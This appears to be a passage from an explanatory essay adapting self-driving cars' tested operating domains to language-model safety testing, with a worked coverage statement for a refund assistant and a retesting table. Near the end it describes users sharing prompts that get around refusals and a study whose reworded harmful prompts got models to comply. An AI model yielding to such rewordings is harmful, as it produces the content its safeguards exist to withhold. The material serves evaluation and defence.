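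Engineers disagree about whether a company can ever show that its scenario list is complete enough. Supporters of such lists argue that layers and driving data make gaps easier to find, and that new kinds of situation become rarer as a fleet covers more miles. If a company has recorded *N* encounters and *n*₁ types have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about *n*₁/*N*. With a million encounters and 500 such types, the chance is about 1 in 2,000.

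The safety engineer Philip Koopman has argued that the remaining surprises may be too numerous to fix one by one. Suppose a car has a dangerous surprise every 100,000 miles. If there are ten types of surprise, each occurring once per million miles, fixing five halves the danger. If there are 100,000 types, each occurring once per 10 billion miles, fixing 100 reduces the danger by 0.1%. The estimate of 1 in 2,000 can't settle this, because it measures how often something new happens, not how dangerous it is.

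ISO 34503 acknowledges that no practical domain definition covers everything a car may meet. It addresses this by making the boundary objective and having the car fall back safely when it leaves the domain. This works for a condition the car can recognise, such as heavy rain, but not for a hazard within the stated limits that nobody thought to list.

### A procedure for language models

The University of York's guidance on autonomous systems asks a company to show three things: that the vehicle is safe within its defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. If the company can't show enough safety within those conditions, it may have to restrict them further. For a language model, this becomes a four-step procedure:

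1. State which configurations the tests cover, factor by factor.
2. Block or flag configurations outside them.
3. Monitor real use for departures.
4. Retest when the model or its use changes.

Suppose the developer of the shop's model tests the refund assistant in two languages, at three context lengths, with two memory settings and two sampling settings. That makes 24 configurations, and 400 trials in each use the whole budget of 9,600. If nothing fails, the coverage statement could read:

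> We tested whether the assistant pays a refund to a customer whose identity it has not verified. The tests covered model version 1 with no fine-tuning, the tool-loop scaffold, the operator's documents, the six customer-service prompts in the test file, and tools for looking up orders, checking identity and paying refunds. They used English or Spanish, contexts of 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 tokens, no memory or memory within a conversation, and low or high temperature, with the address classifier on. There were no failures in 9,600 trials, 400 in each of 24 configurations. With 95% confidence, the failure rate on these kinds of request is below 1.6% in all 24. The tests did not cover other prompts, tools or languages, longer contexts, memory across conversations, or customers who supply stolen identity details. This declaration is valid until the model, scaffold, tools or safeguards change.

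The limit applies to all 24 configurations at once, so it is 1.6% rather than the 0.75% that the rule of three gives for 400 trials. The statement names six prompts instead of "customer-service prompts" for the same reason that a car company shouldn't list "rain" without a limit. A shop that writes its own prompt is therefore outside the tested domain, but the developer can extend the statement by testing a random sample of operators' prompts.

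A developer that hosts the model can check some limits exactly, including the tools and the context length. It has to use a classifier to estimate others, such as the purpose of a system prompt. If 2% of a million daily requests fall outside the tested domain and the classifier catches 80% of those, it will miss 4,000 requests a day. Blocking every unfamiliar configuration would block many harmless products. The developer might instead block only those that combine an untested setting with a tool that can do serious damage, and flag the rest for testing.

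A conversation can also leave the tested domain partway through. When a conversation with the shop's assistant passes 50,000 tokens, the scaffold could disable the payment tool and pass the customer to a member of staff. It should do this between actions, so that it doesn't leave a refund recorded but unpaid. The developer needs to test this handover as well as the ordinary conversation.

Retesting does not always mean repeating everything.

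| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version or fine-tune | Repeat the whole set of tests |
| New version of a tool, scaffold or safeguard | Retest every configuration that uses it |
| An operator wants an untested setting | Test it before adding it to the statement |
| A rare configuration becomes common | Recalculate the average and run more trials there |
| Many requests fall outside the domain | Revise the list of factors and levels |
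| A serious failure inside the domain | Withdraw the statement, reproduce the failure and add it to the tests |

The developer should set the thresholds in advance, such as a configuration's share of use doubling or more than 1% of requests falling outside the tested domain. Otherwise it may be tempted to dismiss each change as too small to matter.

### Where the comparison with cars is weak

A car company can measure rain in millimetres per hour and expect similar test results at 2.4 and 2.5. System prompts have no such scale, and adding one sentence can change a model's behaviour more than adding a thousand others. Testing at the boundary of a domain is therefore straightforward for context length, which is measured in tokens, but poorly defined for system prompts.

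Users also exploit a model's weaknesses by sharing prompts that get around its refusals, whereas few pedestrians try to find out which clothes a car's camera can't detect. Once such a prompt spreads, the mix of requests inside the stated domain changes, even if every configuration stays the same. The developer therefore has to monitor what users ask as well as how operators set up their products.

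Roads usually change slowly, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months, as OpenAI did with the four models in its study of simulated deployments. A car's software changes too, and Waymo drove its 271 million miles with a series of versions. But a new language model can differ so much from the last that old test results are only weak evidence about it.

Other differences make it easier to declare a tested domain for a language model than for a car. If each trial takes a minute and the developer can run 100 at once, it can repeat all 9,600 trials in about an hour and a half. The developer can also read the exact tools and text that the model receives, whereas a car has to infer its surroundings from sensors. Frequent replacement is therefore a good reason to automate the tests and put an expiry condition on the statement, but not to leave the domain undeclared.

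### Checking the claims that developers publish now

Developers already describe their models' safety in system cards, but outsiders can check only some of the claims. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) examined the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for safety claims about self-harm and mental health, violent or harmful content, and bias. It found 56, of which 29 could be tested by sending prompts to the model.

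Eighteen of the other 27 claims concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't reproduce. Six were about one part of the system in isolation, and no prompt could objectively confirm or contradict the remaining three. Such claims may be true and useful, but an operator has to take the developer's word for them.

A claim that can be tested may still lack a suitable test. Moshood and colleagues selected 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, but these were relevant to only 17 of the 29 claims. A prompt on the same broad subject as a claim, such as self-harm, didn't necessarily test that claim. For nine of the 17, a model's compliance with a harmful request would count as evidence against the claim.

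Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. The researchers then made 1,836 variations by changing words, paraphrasing requests or naming a different group of people. Automatic judges flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but complied with a variation. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these, because in most of the others the variation was no longer clearly harmful or the model hadn't really complied. The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims.

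Whether a case contradicts a claim can depend on conditions the card leaves unclear. When discussing a particular bias benchmark, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes declines to answer questions it could answer, but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues counted a list of ethnic slurs as a counterexample. That is fair if the claim covers everything the model writes, but not if it covers only the benchmark. Readers could tell which if the card stated the claim's domain.

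The study also tested each model in a single configuration, with default settings and no system prompt. The three claims for which it found no counterexample could still fail in an operator's product, and the six for which it found one might hold under a stricter prompt. An outsider checking a claim about the shop's assistant would need to know its prompt, tools and other settings, which a coverage statement would list.
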